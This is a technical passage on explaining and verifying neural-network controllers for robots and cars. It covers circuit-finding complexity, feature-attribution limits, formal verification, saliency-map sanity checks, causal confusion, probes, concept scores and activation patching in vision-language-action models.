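Engineers often want to know which units inside the network produced an action. A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour of the whole, with the remaining units switched off or held at set values. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a circuit below a given size is NP-complete if the circuit must match the network on one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it must match on every input. Efficient methods can't guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. Local versions of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, are also NP-complete.

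Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier task. Suppose a computer removes a network's units one by one, in any order. Some removal must break the behaviour, because the full network shows it and an empty one doesn't. By repeatedly halving the list of units, the computer can find such a removal in about ten tests for a network of 1,000 units. This gives a working circuit with one unit that it definitely needs, though any number of the others may be surplus. The researchers suspect that popular circuit-finding methods mostly solve this easier task, which would explain why they often produce interesting circuits that turn out to be too large or that stop matching the network on new inputs.

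Even unlimited computing power would not always produce a single explanation. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts. One part equals x₂, two equal x₁, two are 1 only when x₁ and x₂ differ, and one is always 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of parts are 1. The duplicate parts cancel, so the output always equals x₂.

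The part that carries x₂ reproduces this output by itself. So does a pair of parts, one that carries x₁ and one that indicates whether the inputs differ. An engineer who found the single part would conclude that the system passes x₂ straight through, while one who found the pair would conclude that it works out x₂ by comparison. Both circuits match the full system on every input, and removing parts from the full system doesn't show which one it uses, since removing any one of the first five changes the output. Preferring the smaller circuit is a reasonable convention, but the smaller circuit isn't necessarily the real mechanism.

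### What importance scores leave open

Many tools avoid these searches by scoring each input's importance. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) concerns scoring methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its output at some baseline. A method is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, the scores for that model are the sums of the scores for the other two. Two well-known methods, Shapley values and integrated gradients, have both properties.

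Let x be a car's closing speed, scaled so that 1 is its speed at the moment in question, and consider two networks that set the braking force:

f(x) = ReLU(x)  g(x) = 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both networks output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0 and only one input, any complete method must therefore give x a score of 1 in both. But at x = 1, a slightly higher speed would increase the braking in f and reduce it in g. An engineer can't tell from the score which would happen.

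The theorem extends this to any score and any behaviour near the input. If the class of possible models is rich enough, some model has both. Anyone who has only the scores can therefore do no better than guess how the model responds to small changes in the input. Engineers can still find out in other ways, such as raising x to 1.05 and running the network again.

The theorem's proof relies on complicated functions with many linear pieces, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for separate inputs can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It also proves that scoring whole groups can work.

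### Proving what a network never does

These hardness results don't show that any particular robot is hard to explain. No known efficient method solves every case of an NP-complete problem, but the network in a given car may be a case that one can solve. The proofs use networks built to contain logic puzzles, and training has no obvious tendency to produce such networks. However, Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far gives little reason to expect trained networks to have a structure that makes explanations easier to compute, so each network has to be tested.

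Formal verification is the most developed attempt. A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a forbidden output, and either proves that no input in the range produces that output or finds one that does. Take network B from the previous section:

brake = ReLU(v) − ReLU(d) + ReLU(d − v)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the car never brakes when the gap d is between 5 and 10 metres and the closing speed v is between −1 and 3 metres per second. In this range d is positive and d − v is at least 2, so two of the three units are always on, which leaves two cases. If v is zero or more, the output is v − d + (d − v), which is zero. If v is negative, the output is −d + (d − v), or −v, which is positive. The proof therefore fails, and v = −1 with d = 5 is a counterexample. This is the earlier fault, where the car brakes for a vehicle that is driving away.

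In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied the same idea to much larger networks. Their program considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when it has to. They tested it on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units and uses data about the aircraft and a nearby intruder to advise the aircraft to stay on course or turn. Three hundred units have about 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations, but many units turned out not to matter for a given question.

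Katz and colleagues proved that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does if the intruder is close enough and on a collision course. Testing couldn't establish either result, because the inputs vary continuously, so nobody can try them all.

Such a proof does not explain why the network recommends one turn rather than another. If the engineer in the earlier example considers only approaching objects, a verifier can prove that neither network A nor network B ever brakes in that range, even though only A has a unit that stands for "closing too fast". The guarantee may be more useful to a certifier than an explanation. But it covers only the dangers that someone thought to specify, and an investigator is often dealing with a danger that nobody specified.

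### Explanations that come with a proof

A verifier can also help find explanations. To check a proposed sufficient reason, it fixes those inputs, lets the others vary and tries to prove that the decision can't change. To find a reason, a program can start with every input fixed and release the inputs one at a time, keeping an input free whenever the proof still succeeds. In the braking network, releasing the camera input first leads to "radar and night", and releasing the night input first leads to "camera and radar". Both reasons are guaranteed to be sufficient with no surplus inputs, but which one the engineer gets depends on the order.

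*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) develops a version for sequences of steps, since a robot makes many decisions in a row. Knowing how one step constrains the next can shorten the explanation. Suppose the car brakes twice at night, half a second apart. Explaining each decision separately takes four values, the radar reading and whether it is night at each moment. But if it is night at the first moment, it is still night at the second, so three values are enough. The method found explanations much more efficiently than competing methods, though only for simple controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It should work for any network that acts over a fixed number of steps, but scaling it up is the main open problem.

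Hadad and colleagues used verification to find circuits. A verifier tries to prove that a candidate circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every input in a small region around a sample image. A program then removes parts of the circuit one at a time for as long as the proof succeeds. They compared this method with the usual one, which tests the circuit only on sampled inputs.

| Images | Time, sampling | Time, with proof | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Average circuit size, sampling / proof |
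|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.23 s | 50 min | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.31 s | 10 min | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 17 min | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (taxiing aircraft) | 0.01 s | 3 min | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 |

Sizes are in single units for MNIST and in image filters for the others. All the circuits found with proofs held across the region and needed only about one to three extra parts on average. This suggests that most circuits found by sampling are missing something small but important. But the regions contain only slight changes in pixel values, so a proven circuit for a traffic sign could still fail in fog.

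### Current limits on size

The annual verification competition gives a good idea of what is currently possible. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which two developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, solved 3,108. The competition still uses the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, although some of those problems originally took days to solve.

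The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a problem is, which also depends on how many inputs can vary and by how much. Some problems for that classifier allow changes to one pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values. Another set of problems includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

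The problems closest to robotics show how narrow the guarantees can be. In one set, the verifier checks whether an indoor robot's vision network still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly, by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. To avoid varying every pixel, the designers put an image generator in front of the controller, so the verifier varies only four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that change the surroundings. The proof covers whole scenes, but only those the generator can produce.

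Some problems include the feedback loop between the robot and its surroundings. In one set, the goal is to prove that a simulated drone's controller is stable, and in another, that a controller always keeps the system within a safe set of states. These networks are tiny, with 275 parameters for the drone and up to about 4,000 for the safety problems.

Verifiers can be wrong too. The program in fourth place gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a robot's computer rounds numbers, which can matter when an output is very close to a threshold.

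Vision-language-action models are well beyond these limits. They typically have billions of parameters and use transformers, which are particularly hard to verify. The competition's vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters because their designers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to verify them.

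## Experiments that highlight the inputs behind an action

Most networks that control robots from camera images are too large for a verifier to check, so engineers run experiments on them. In the most common kind, they estimate how much each part of the input affected an action and display the result as a saliency map, a picture in which the most influential pixels are brightest. These maps are easy to make and view, but researchers have found it much harder to work out which ones are faithful and what people can safely conclude from them.

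### Four ways to make a saliency map

The simplest map uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input rises slightly and the others stay the same. Take a controller that brakes like network A, but with a maximum force of 1:

brake = ReLU(v − d) − ReLU(v − d − 1)

As before, v is the closing speed and d is the gap.

| v | d | Brake | Gradient for v | Gradient for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
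| 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the gradients correctly show that more speed means more braking and a wider gap means less. In the second row, the car is closing fast and brakes fully, and its speed and the gap are the only reasons it brakes. Both gradients are still zero, because a slight change in speed or gap would leave the brakes fully on.

Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline input x̄, which stands for the absence of anything notable, and moving in a straight line to the real input x. If S is the output, the score for input i is

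scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

Each input's score is its average gradient along the line, multiplied by how far the input moved. With a baseline of v = 0 and d = 0, the braking in the second row rises to 1 over the first quarter of the line and then stays there. The average gradient is 0.25 for the speed and −0.25 for the gap, so the speed scores 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 and the gap scores 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5. The scores add up to 1, the actual braking force.

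The gap's score is negative because the gap widens along this line, which reduces the braking, while the rising speed increases it. If the baseline is a stationary car 10 metres from the object, the speed scores 0.43 and the gap 0.57, so the gap counts in favour of braking. Both answers are correct for their baselines. For images, the baseline is typically all zeros, which is black. A black pixel then always scores zero, which is a problem if the pedestrian is wearing black.

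Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where units still correspond to places in the image. The layer contains many activation maps, each responding to a different pattern. If Aᵏ is the k-th activation map and αₖ is the output's gradient averaged over that map, the saliency map is

ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The result is coarser than a pixel gradient, and the ReLU hides regions that push the output down.

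Occlusion covers part of the image with a grey patch or a blur, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. It needs no gradients, but a patched image is unlike anything in training, so the output may change because of the patch itself rather than what it hides. Occlusion can also miss redundant inputs. If a network brakes for either of two lights on the car ahead, covering one light at a time changes nothing.

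### Shifting the pixels that PilotNet used

NVIDIA's engineers made an early map for their steering network, by then called PilotNet. Their method, described in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017), used activations instead of gradients. They averaged the activations in each convolutional layer, enlarged the top layer's average to the size of the layer below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the camera image. The maps highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, on an unmarked road, the parked cars along its side, but not a line from a pedestrian crossing.

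This method leaves out the network's last three layers, which turn the visual features into a steering command. Replacing the weights in those layers with random ones would not change the map. The team therefore needed separate evidence that the highlighted pixels controlled the steering. They widened the highlighted regions in 200 images by 30 pixels and shifted them sideways while leaving the background in place. The steering changed in proportion to the shift, by nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

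This is good evidence that the highlighted regions mattered. But the team reported medians, so individual images may have behaved differently, and they did not compare the regions with others of the same size. They also concluded that PilotNet learns features that "make sense" to a human, which goes beyond what they tested. The test shows that parked cars affect the steering, but not whether the network treats them as the edge of the road.

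### Maps that survive a scrambled network

Many saliency maps come without any such test, and people judge them by whether they look sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed why this is risky. The researchers took trained image classifiers, replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

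Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the team randomised the network's layers, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, did not. Integrated-gradients maps changed only partly. Their positive and negative scores were scrambled almost immediately, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised.

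In a second test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised over 95% of the training examples and did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the networks had learned to recognise it.

Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. The two looked very similar. A pedestrian on a pale road has strong edges, so some methods could outline the pedestrian even if the network had learned nothing about pedestrians.

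*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that these results depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. This makes the method less hopeless than it seemed, but engineers can't rely on a pass from a different task. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the scrambling on a vision transformer and found that the most stable method's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals. It also found that two images can have similar maps even when the network processes them quite differently.

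### Stories about game-playing agents

People can also read too much into a saliency map that is sensitive to the network. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that researchers had drawn from saliency maps of game-playing networks. Forty explained the network's behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence. The team then tested three such explanations by editing the game's state, so that every altered screen was one the game could produce.

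One explanation was that networks trained to play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, aim to tunnel through the wall. They often open a tunnel, and it is bright on the saliency map. When the team moved the brick pattern sideways, however, the tunnel became dimmer on the left and brighter on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

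In Amidar, a maze game, the maps often showed the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure. The team froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The network played worse by varying amounts, but the maps hardly changed. The third explanation was that enemies become brighter on the maps as they approach the player. Measurements showed almost no relationship between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player.

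These tests cast more doubt on how people interpreted the maps than on the maps themselves. A network might have learned to exploit tunnels on only one side of the screen, in which case the map should dim when the tunnel is on the other side. The mistake was to conclude that the network aims at tunnels because the tunnel was bright on the map. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, which experiments can then test. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers have still used the maps mainly for exploratory analysis.

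### Braking because the brake light is on

A policy can also respond to inputs that seem relevant, but for the wrong reasons. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes.

Suppose the dashboard brake light comes on one frame after the driver presses the pedal. At 30 frames a second, a two-second stop contains 60 braking frames, and the light is on in 59 of them. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on makes two errors, on the first frame of the stop and the first frame after it, so its training error is tiny. But on the road it never starts braking, because the light can't come on until the car brakes. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on seeing the pedestrian instead, and it drives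 better despite having less information.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. When they added a symbol for the previous move to the Pong screen, the trained policy predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. They also cite a study of driving in a realistic video game. Policies that received the car's recent path as an extra input were better at predicting demonstrations they hadn't been trained on, but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for policies without it.

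A faithful saliency map of the brake-light policy would highlight the light, which would rightly worry an engineer. But the map would also highlight the light if the policy used it harmlessly, only to keep braking smoothly after a pedestrian had triggered the stop. The map shows that the light matters, but not whether the policy uses it dangerously.

The misleading cue is often something like the robot's current speed or previous action, rather than a separate object. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and policies that repeat their previous action because recent observations reveal it. If a policy receives several frames, it can work out the car's motion from almost anything in view, including a pedestrian. When an explanation highlights a pedestrian, the policy might therefore be using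 the pedestrian's image to estimate the car's own speed. The paper calls causal confusion "a standing hazard" of imitation learning, and lists recent general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

De Haan and colleagues addressed the problem by experimenting with the policy. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then either ran versions with different inputs switched off to see which performed best, or asked an expert what to do where the versions disagreed. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) instead uses saliency during training to discourage a robot arm's policy from relying on background objects.

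### Tests on robot policies since 2025

Some recent robotics papers still present saliency maps as illustrations. *PointMapPolicy* (2025) adapts Grad-CAM to a policy that generates movements by refining random noise, and reports that the highlighted regions are consistent with the task. *AimBot* (2025) shows attention, the weighting a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input, for one of the model's many attention heads. These pictures may be accurate, but how they look is weak evidence of that.

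*GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) combines gradients and attention over all 32 noise-refining steps of Evo-1, a small VLA, to make maps that rank image patches. To test the maps, the team erased the highest-ranked patches each time the policy received new images and let the simulated robot act on what was left. The table gives the percentage of successful runs across 50 tasks.

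| Patches erased | Random patches | Ranked by attention alone | Ranked by GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.8 | 35.4 | 18.8 |
| 30% | 49.2 | 17.0 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 33.2 | 10.2 | 3.2 |

The maps clearly found patches that the policy needed. Their advantage over attention is less certain, because the team tuned their own method on similar tests but did not tune the attention method. On a second set of tasks, with two cameras, attention did better when the team erased 10% or 30% of the patches.

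Agrawal and colleagues also measured how much erasing patches changed the robot's next planned movement, while the robot continued to act on undamaged images. Across the 50 tasks, attention scored slightly higher than GRAF-VLA on this measure, even though erasing GRAF-VLA's patches caused many more failures. A test of a robot's single decisions can therefore favour a different explanation method from a test of the whole task.

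The maps also highlighted corners of the image that had nothing to do with the task. The team attributes this to vision transformers storing information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own. If so, the maps correctly show which patches the network uses, but a person looking at those corners will not see the reason for the action.

*Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) applies a similar test to simulated robots that follow written directions, with a new map for each decision. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, went further and measured how inputs affect the outcome of a whole task. They divided a successful run into phases according to changes in the robot's movement. They then replaced one type of input, such as the wrist camera's images, during one phase and let the robot continue from wherever this left it. Each input's score is a Shapley value, which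 measures how much restoring that input changes success on average, across many combinations of the other inputs.

In 25 of the 30 simulated tasks, the most important type of input changed between phases. Replacing the inputs that this method ranked highest reduced success more than replacing those with the largest immediate effect on the robot's movement. On the paper's summary measure, the losses were 0.81 for this method, 0.67 for ranking by immediate effect, and 0.28 for a random ranking.

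The method takes a great deal of computing. Five phases and four types of input give 20 scores to estimate, which requires 128 × 21 = 2,688 simulated runs for a single task. An investigator could do this only with a good simulator, and the answer would be fairly general, such as "the wrist camera mattered early on".

### Delayed effects and safety limits

Kim and Park found that an early disturbance can grow. For pairs of inputs that seemed to back each other up, replacing the earlier one left the robot's hand an average of 2.4 centimetres off its original path at first and 10.5 centimetres off later. The robot often still completed the task by another route.

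*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods designed for single classifications, such as saliency maps, can show which features led a robot to turn left, but not how the turn helps it reach its goal or how it will deal with the consequences. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) adds that a robot must balance progress against safety limits, and that saliency maps were not designed to explain this balance.

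Methods for explaining sequences of actions already exist. Planning programs, which choose actions using an explicit model of the task, can record that one step makes another possible, such as opening a cupboard before taking out the medicine. They can also compare the chosen plan with an alternative the user suggests. A trained policy may have no explicit plan, so researchers summarise its behaviour, for example by showing what it does in a few important situations.

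Shefin and colleagues train two additional networks to predict the consequences of a policy's actions, one for progress on the task and one for safety. The safety network estimates

risk(s, a) = expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

where cₖ is the safety cost k steps after taking action a in situation s, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later costs less weight. Suppose a delivery robot turns into a corridor where it has a 50% chance of a collision two steps later. If a collision costs 1 and γ is 0.9, the risk of the turn is 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.41, even if the current camera image contains nothing dangerous.

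The method groups similar situations into a graph and labels each action with its estimated progress and risk, and with whether the task or safety motivated it. The graph helped find real weaknesses, as attacks that used it to target risky situations reduced one simulated agent's safety by about 72%. The risk estimates were fairly rough, with errors of up to about a third.

But the two networks predict what the policy's actions will lead to; they don't explain how the policy chose them. The policy may never have calculated a risk, so a label saying that it turned "for safety" could be plausible without being faithful.

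### From a highlighted object to a rule

*Network Analysis for Explanation* (Kuwajima and Tanaka, 2017) objects that heat maps show the areas a model uses but not how it reaches its conclusion. Suppose one car brakes only if a pedestrian is in its lane, and another brakes if a pedestrian is anywhere in view. When a pedestrian steps into the lane, both cars brake, both maps highlight the pedestrian, and covering the pedestrian in the image releases the brakes in both. The maps correctly show what the cars are sensitive to, but an engineer has to move the pedestrian onto the pavement to find out which rule each car follows. The impossibility theorems for importance scores show a similar limitation more generally.

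*What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie et al., 2026) used this kind of experiment to study how a simulated robot arm chose between objects. The arm put an object into a container almost every time when nothing else was in the scene. With three other objects of the same colour in view, it picked up the right one only 39% of the time, but when it did, it lifted and placed the object nearly as well as before. With two extra containers of the same shape, it picked up the right object 97.5% of the time but usually failed to place it correctly. The policy seems to have identified objects mainly by colour and containers mainly by shape, at least among the items tested.

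A saliency map of a successful run could highlight the correct object without revealing that the policy relied on colour. Chavan and colleagues treat their attention maps as diagnostic rather than causal. Their experiments also suggested a fix. Pasting distracting objects into the training images raised success in the hardest simulated scenes from 14% to 64%. But they found the reliance on colour and shape because they had chosen to vary those features. The same scenes might not have exposed reliance on something else, such as the object's shadow.

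## Experiments on the network's internal activity

Varying a scene can show that a robot relies on colour, but not where in the network colour affects the choice of object. To find that out, researchers study the activations between the cameras and the motors. They can fairly easily find information such as "wet road" in those activations, but to show that the network uses it, they have to change the activations and see whether the robot acts differently.

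### Information that a network holds but ignores

A linear probe is a small formula that predicts a property of the situation from the activations a₁ … aₙ of one layer:

prediction = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Researchers record the activations in many situations, label each situation "wet" or "dry", and fit w and b to the labels without changing the robot's own weights. If the probe is accurate in new situations, the layer contains the property in a form that a single weighted sum can extract.

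Suppose a braking network has two hidden units. The first is h₁ = ReLU(v − d), which compares the closing speed with the gap, and h₂ is 1 on a wet road and 0 on a dry one. The output is

brake = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

A probe with weights 0 and 1 identifies the road surface perfectly, but the road surface has no effect on the brakes. An engineer who trusted the probe would wrongly conclude that the car adjusts its braking for rain.

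Researchers can test whether a network uses what a probe found by deleting it and running the robot again. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained probes on the network of a simulated robot arm, and the probes accounted for 97–98% of the variation in the arm's movements. When they removed the probes' directions from the activations, the arm failed its tasks. This suggests that the network needed those directions, but the deletion could also have caused the failures by damaging the network more generally. The test is more convincing when deleting a random direction of the same size does much less harm.

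### Concept scores and their uncertainty

A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for something a person has named. To find the vector for "dark", researchers record the activations for a set of dark images and a set of light ones, and fit a boundary between the two groups. The vector v points across the boundary towards the dark side. They then calculate how the network's output f would respond if the activations moved slightly that way:

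sensitivity = (∂f/∂a₁)v₁ + … + (∂f/∂aₙ)vₙ

The concept's score is the share of test images for which the sensitivity is positive.

In the braking network, the output's gradient is 1 for h₁ (while that unit is on) and 0 for h₂. If the vector for "wet" is (0, 1), the sensitivity is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The score is then also 0, which is correct because wetness doesn't increase braking. But if the cars in the wet examples happened to be closing slightly faster, tilting the vector to (0.05, 1), the sensitivity would be 0.05 whenever h₁ is on. Because the score depends only on the sensitivity's sign, it would jump from 0 to 1.

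In *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024) developed BaTCAVe, which deals with part of this problem. It estimates a range of plausible vectors instead of one and reports how much the score varies among them. If some vectors tilt one way and some the other, the average score is middling and the spread is large. They advise engineers to reject a score if the boundary fails to separate the examples. If the boundary does separate them, they advise trusting the score when the spread is small and treating it as one of several possible explanations when the spread is large.

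In one test, a simulated arm lifted a cube using position readings instead of a camera. For upward movements, the cube's data scored 0.98 ± 0.10 and the gripper's opening scored 0.39 ± 0.48. The largest possible spread for an average of 0.39 is 0.49, so the second score is almost no evidence of whether the gripper's opening matters.

The method was more useful on a small wheeled robot that decides whether its path is blocked. The researchers retrained its network on pictures of an orange box, and many of the 20 engineering students they surveyed guessed that it had learned to detect orange. The concept scores suggested that it had learned to detect darkness instead. Changing the box's brightness changed the network's confidence. This is better evidence than the scores because it tests the network directly. When the team retrained only the last layer, orange became more important relative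 to darkness, as they had intended.

Scores can have a small spread even when the test uses the wrong concept. If all the dark examples are also large, a vector for "dark" may consistently measure size as well as darkness. Scores are also easy to misread. In a simulated driving test, the concept "black", which tends to go with road surface, scored 0 in the last image-processing layer and 0.82 in a later one. Sagar and colleagues concluded that the driving errors did not originate in the image-processing layers. But the score of 0 means only that moving towards "black" never increased the steering output and could have reduced it every time.

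### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. One example uses the earlier controller, which brakes when the camera detects an object by day or when the radar detects one at night. Its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(C − N) and h₂ = ReLU(R + N − 1). All the runs in this example take place at night, and the camera detects an object in each.

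| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the object | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Radar misses the object | 0 | 0 | no |
| Radar misses it, h₁ copied from the first run | 0 | 0 | no |
| Radar misses it, h₂ copied from the first run | 0 | 1 | yes |

The patches show that h₂ carried the signal and h₁ did not.

Patching can mislead too. If the researcher copies h₁ from a daytime run, the car also brakes, but through a path that never operates at night. Copied activations can put a network into a state that no real situation would produce, and its behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

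In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) describe two other common replacements: zero and the activation's average over a dataset. They also give an example of copying, in which they took activations from a sound-classifying network's run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and put them into its run on a recording of rain. Copying the activations of any one of the first three feed-forward modules (the part of each layer that processes each position separately) changed the network's answer to "vacuum cleaner".

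Exact patching needs a separate run for every place that someone wants to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one calculation of gradients. If M is the output measure, a the original activations and a′ the ones to be copied in, then

effect ≈ (∂M/∂a₁)(a′₁ − a₁) + … + (∂M/∂aₙ)(a′ₙ − aₙ)

This estimate can fail for the same reason as a gradient map. Suppose a unit in the earlier controller, the one that has a maximum braking force, holds u = v − d. At u = −1 the gradient is zero, so attribution patching predicts that copying in u = 4 will have no effect. In fact, it would apply the brakes fully.

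### The layout of a vision-language-action model

Most recent work of this kind concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA divides the camera images and the instruction into small pieces and keeps a list of activations for each piece. Each layer reads these lists and adds its results to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they usually probe and patch it.

Many VLAs have two main parts. A backbone, adapted from a model trained on images and text, processes the scene and the instruction. A smaller action expert then produces the movements. In π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, the expert has 18 layers, each of which can read the backbone's activations. It plans 50 movements at a time, starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. GR00T N1.5, from NVIDIA, has four intermediate layers between its backbone and a 16-layer action network. In SmolVLA,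 a much smaller model, the expert's layers alternate between reading the backbone and processing the planned movements. OpenVLA-OFT has no separate expert and runs everything through one 32-layer language model.

### One task's activations in another task's scene

Grant and colleagues studied these four models, a fifth VLA called X-VLA, and ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions. They did more than 420,000 runs, nearly all in simulation. In their main experiment, they recorded the activations while a robot did task A, then inserted them at every step while the robot faced the scene for task B. They reasoned that the robot would adapt task A to the new scene if it understood the task as a goal, but would repeat the old path if it had memorised a movement.

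To measure the outcome, they compared the direction of the robot's commands with those from ordinary runs of A and B:

Δ = cos(injected run, task A) − cos(injected run, task B)

The cosine is 1 if two sets of commands point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. With cosines of 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, Δ is 0.7 and A wins. If both tasks begin by lowering the arm, the cosines might be 0.95 and 0.93, so Δ is only 0.02. Any Δ between −0.05 and 0.05 is a tie. The headline override rate is the share of cases that A wins after ties are excluded. A second rate includes ties and counts every Δ above zero as a win for A.

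| Model | Success at task B during injection | Override, ties excluded | Override, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0% | 99.8% | 52.8% (hand velocity) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (hand velocity) |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The π0.5 result comes from 1,968 episodes and hardly depends on ties. X-VLA's result does depend on them, because 60% of its steps were ties when judged by the direction of its commands. Its override rate is 39.5% with those steps included. The two rates marked "hand velocity" compare the movement of the robot's hand instead of its commands, so they aren't directly comparable with the other rows. ACT's result is uninformative because the injection did not change its output.

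The contrast between π0.5 and SmolVLA is also less clear than it looks. SmolVLA's 52.1% combines results from injections into its action expert, where A won 78.6% of the time, and into its backbone, where A won 25.6%. The researchers also replaced less of SmolVLA's activity, overwriting only what one module in each layer added to the residual stream, whereas in π0.5 they overwrote the whole stream.

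The content of the injected activations clearly mattered. When the team injected random activations of the same size into π0.5, A won 45.5% of 200 runs, close to the 50% expected by chance. But the high rate for π0.5 may be mostly a consequence of where they injected. They overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers at all 50 movement positions, which leaves almost nothing downstream that could respond to the new scene. The expert refines noise by adding corrections, and after the injection every correction comes from task A. The paper's own algebra gives

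movement = A's recorded movement + (new noise − A's noise)

With the same starting noise, the output matched A's recorded movement exactly. This shows that π0.5's final layers specify a particular movement, not a goal such as "pick up the cup", which is roughly what one would expect from the last stage of a network that produces movements. The experiment doesn't show that π0.5 ignores the scene when nobody interferes with it.

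The experiment on a real arm, a UR10e running π0.5, has the same limitation. Injecting activations from a block-stacking run while the instruction asked for a toy to go into a bowl made the arm stack blocks in 26 of 26 runs. With the tasks swapped, the arm did the injected task in 18 of 26 runs, and in the other 8 it reached for the toy but failed to grip it. Without injection the arm never did the task it hadn't been instructed to do, and with random activations it did so once in 48 runs. When the object was moved 10–15 centimetres from its recorded position, the hand went to the old position in 50 of 50 injected runs and closed on empty air, or on another block if one was there. Without injection, the arm reached for the object in its new place.

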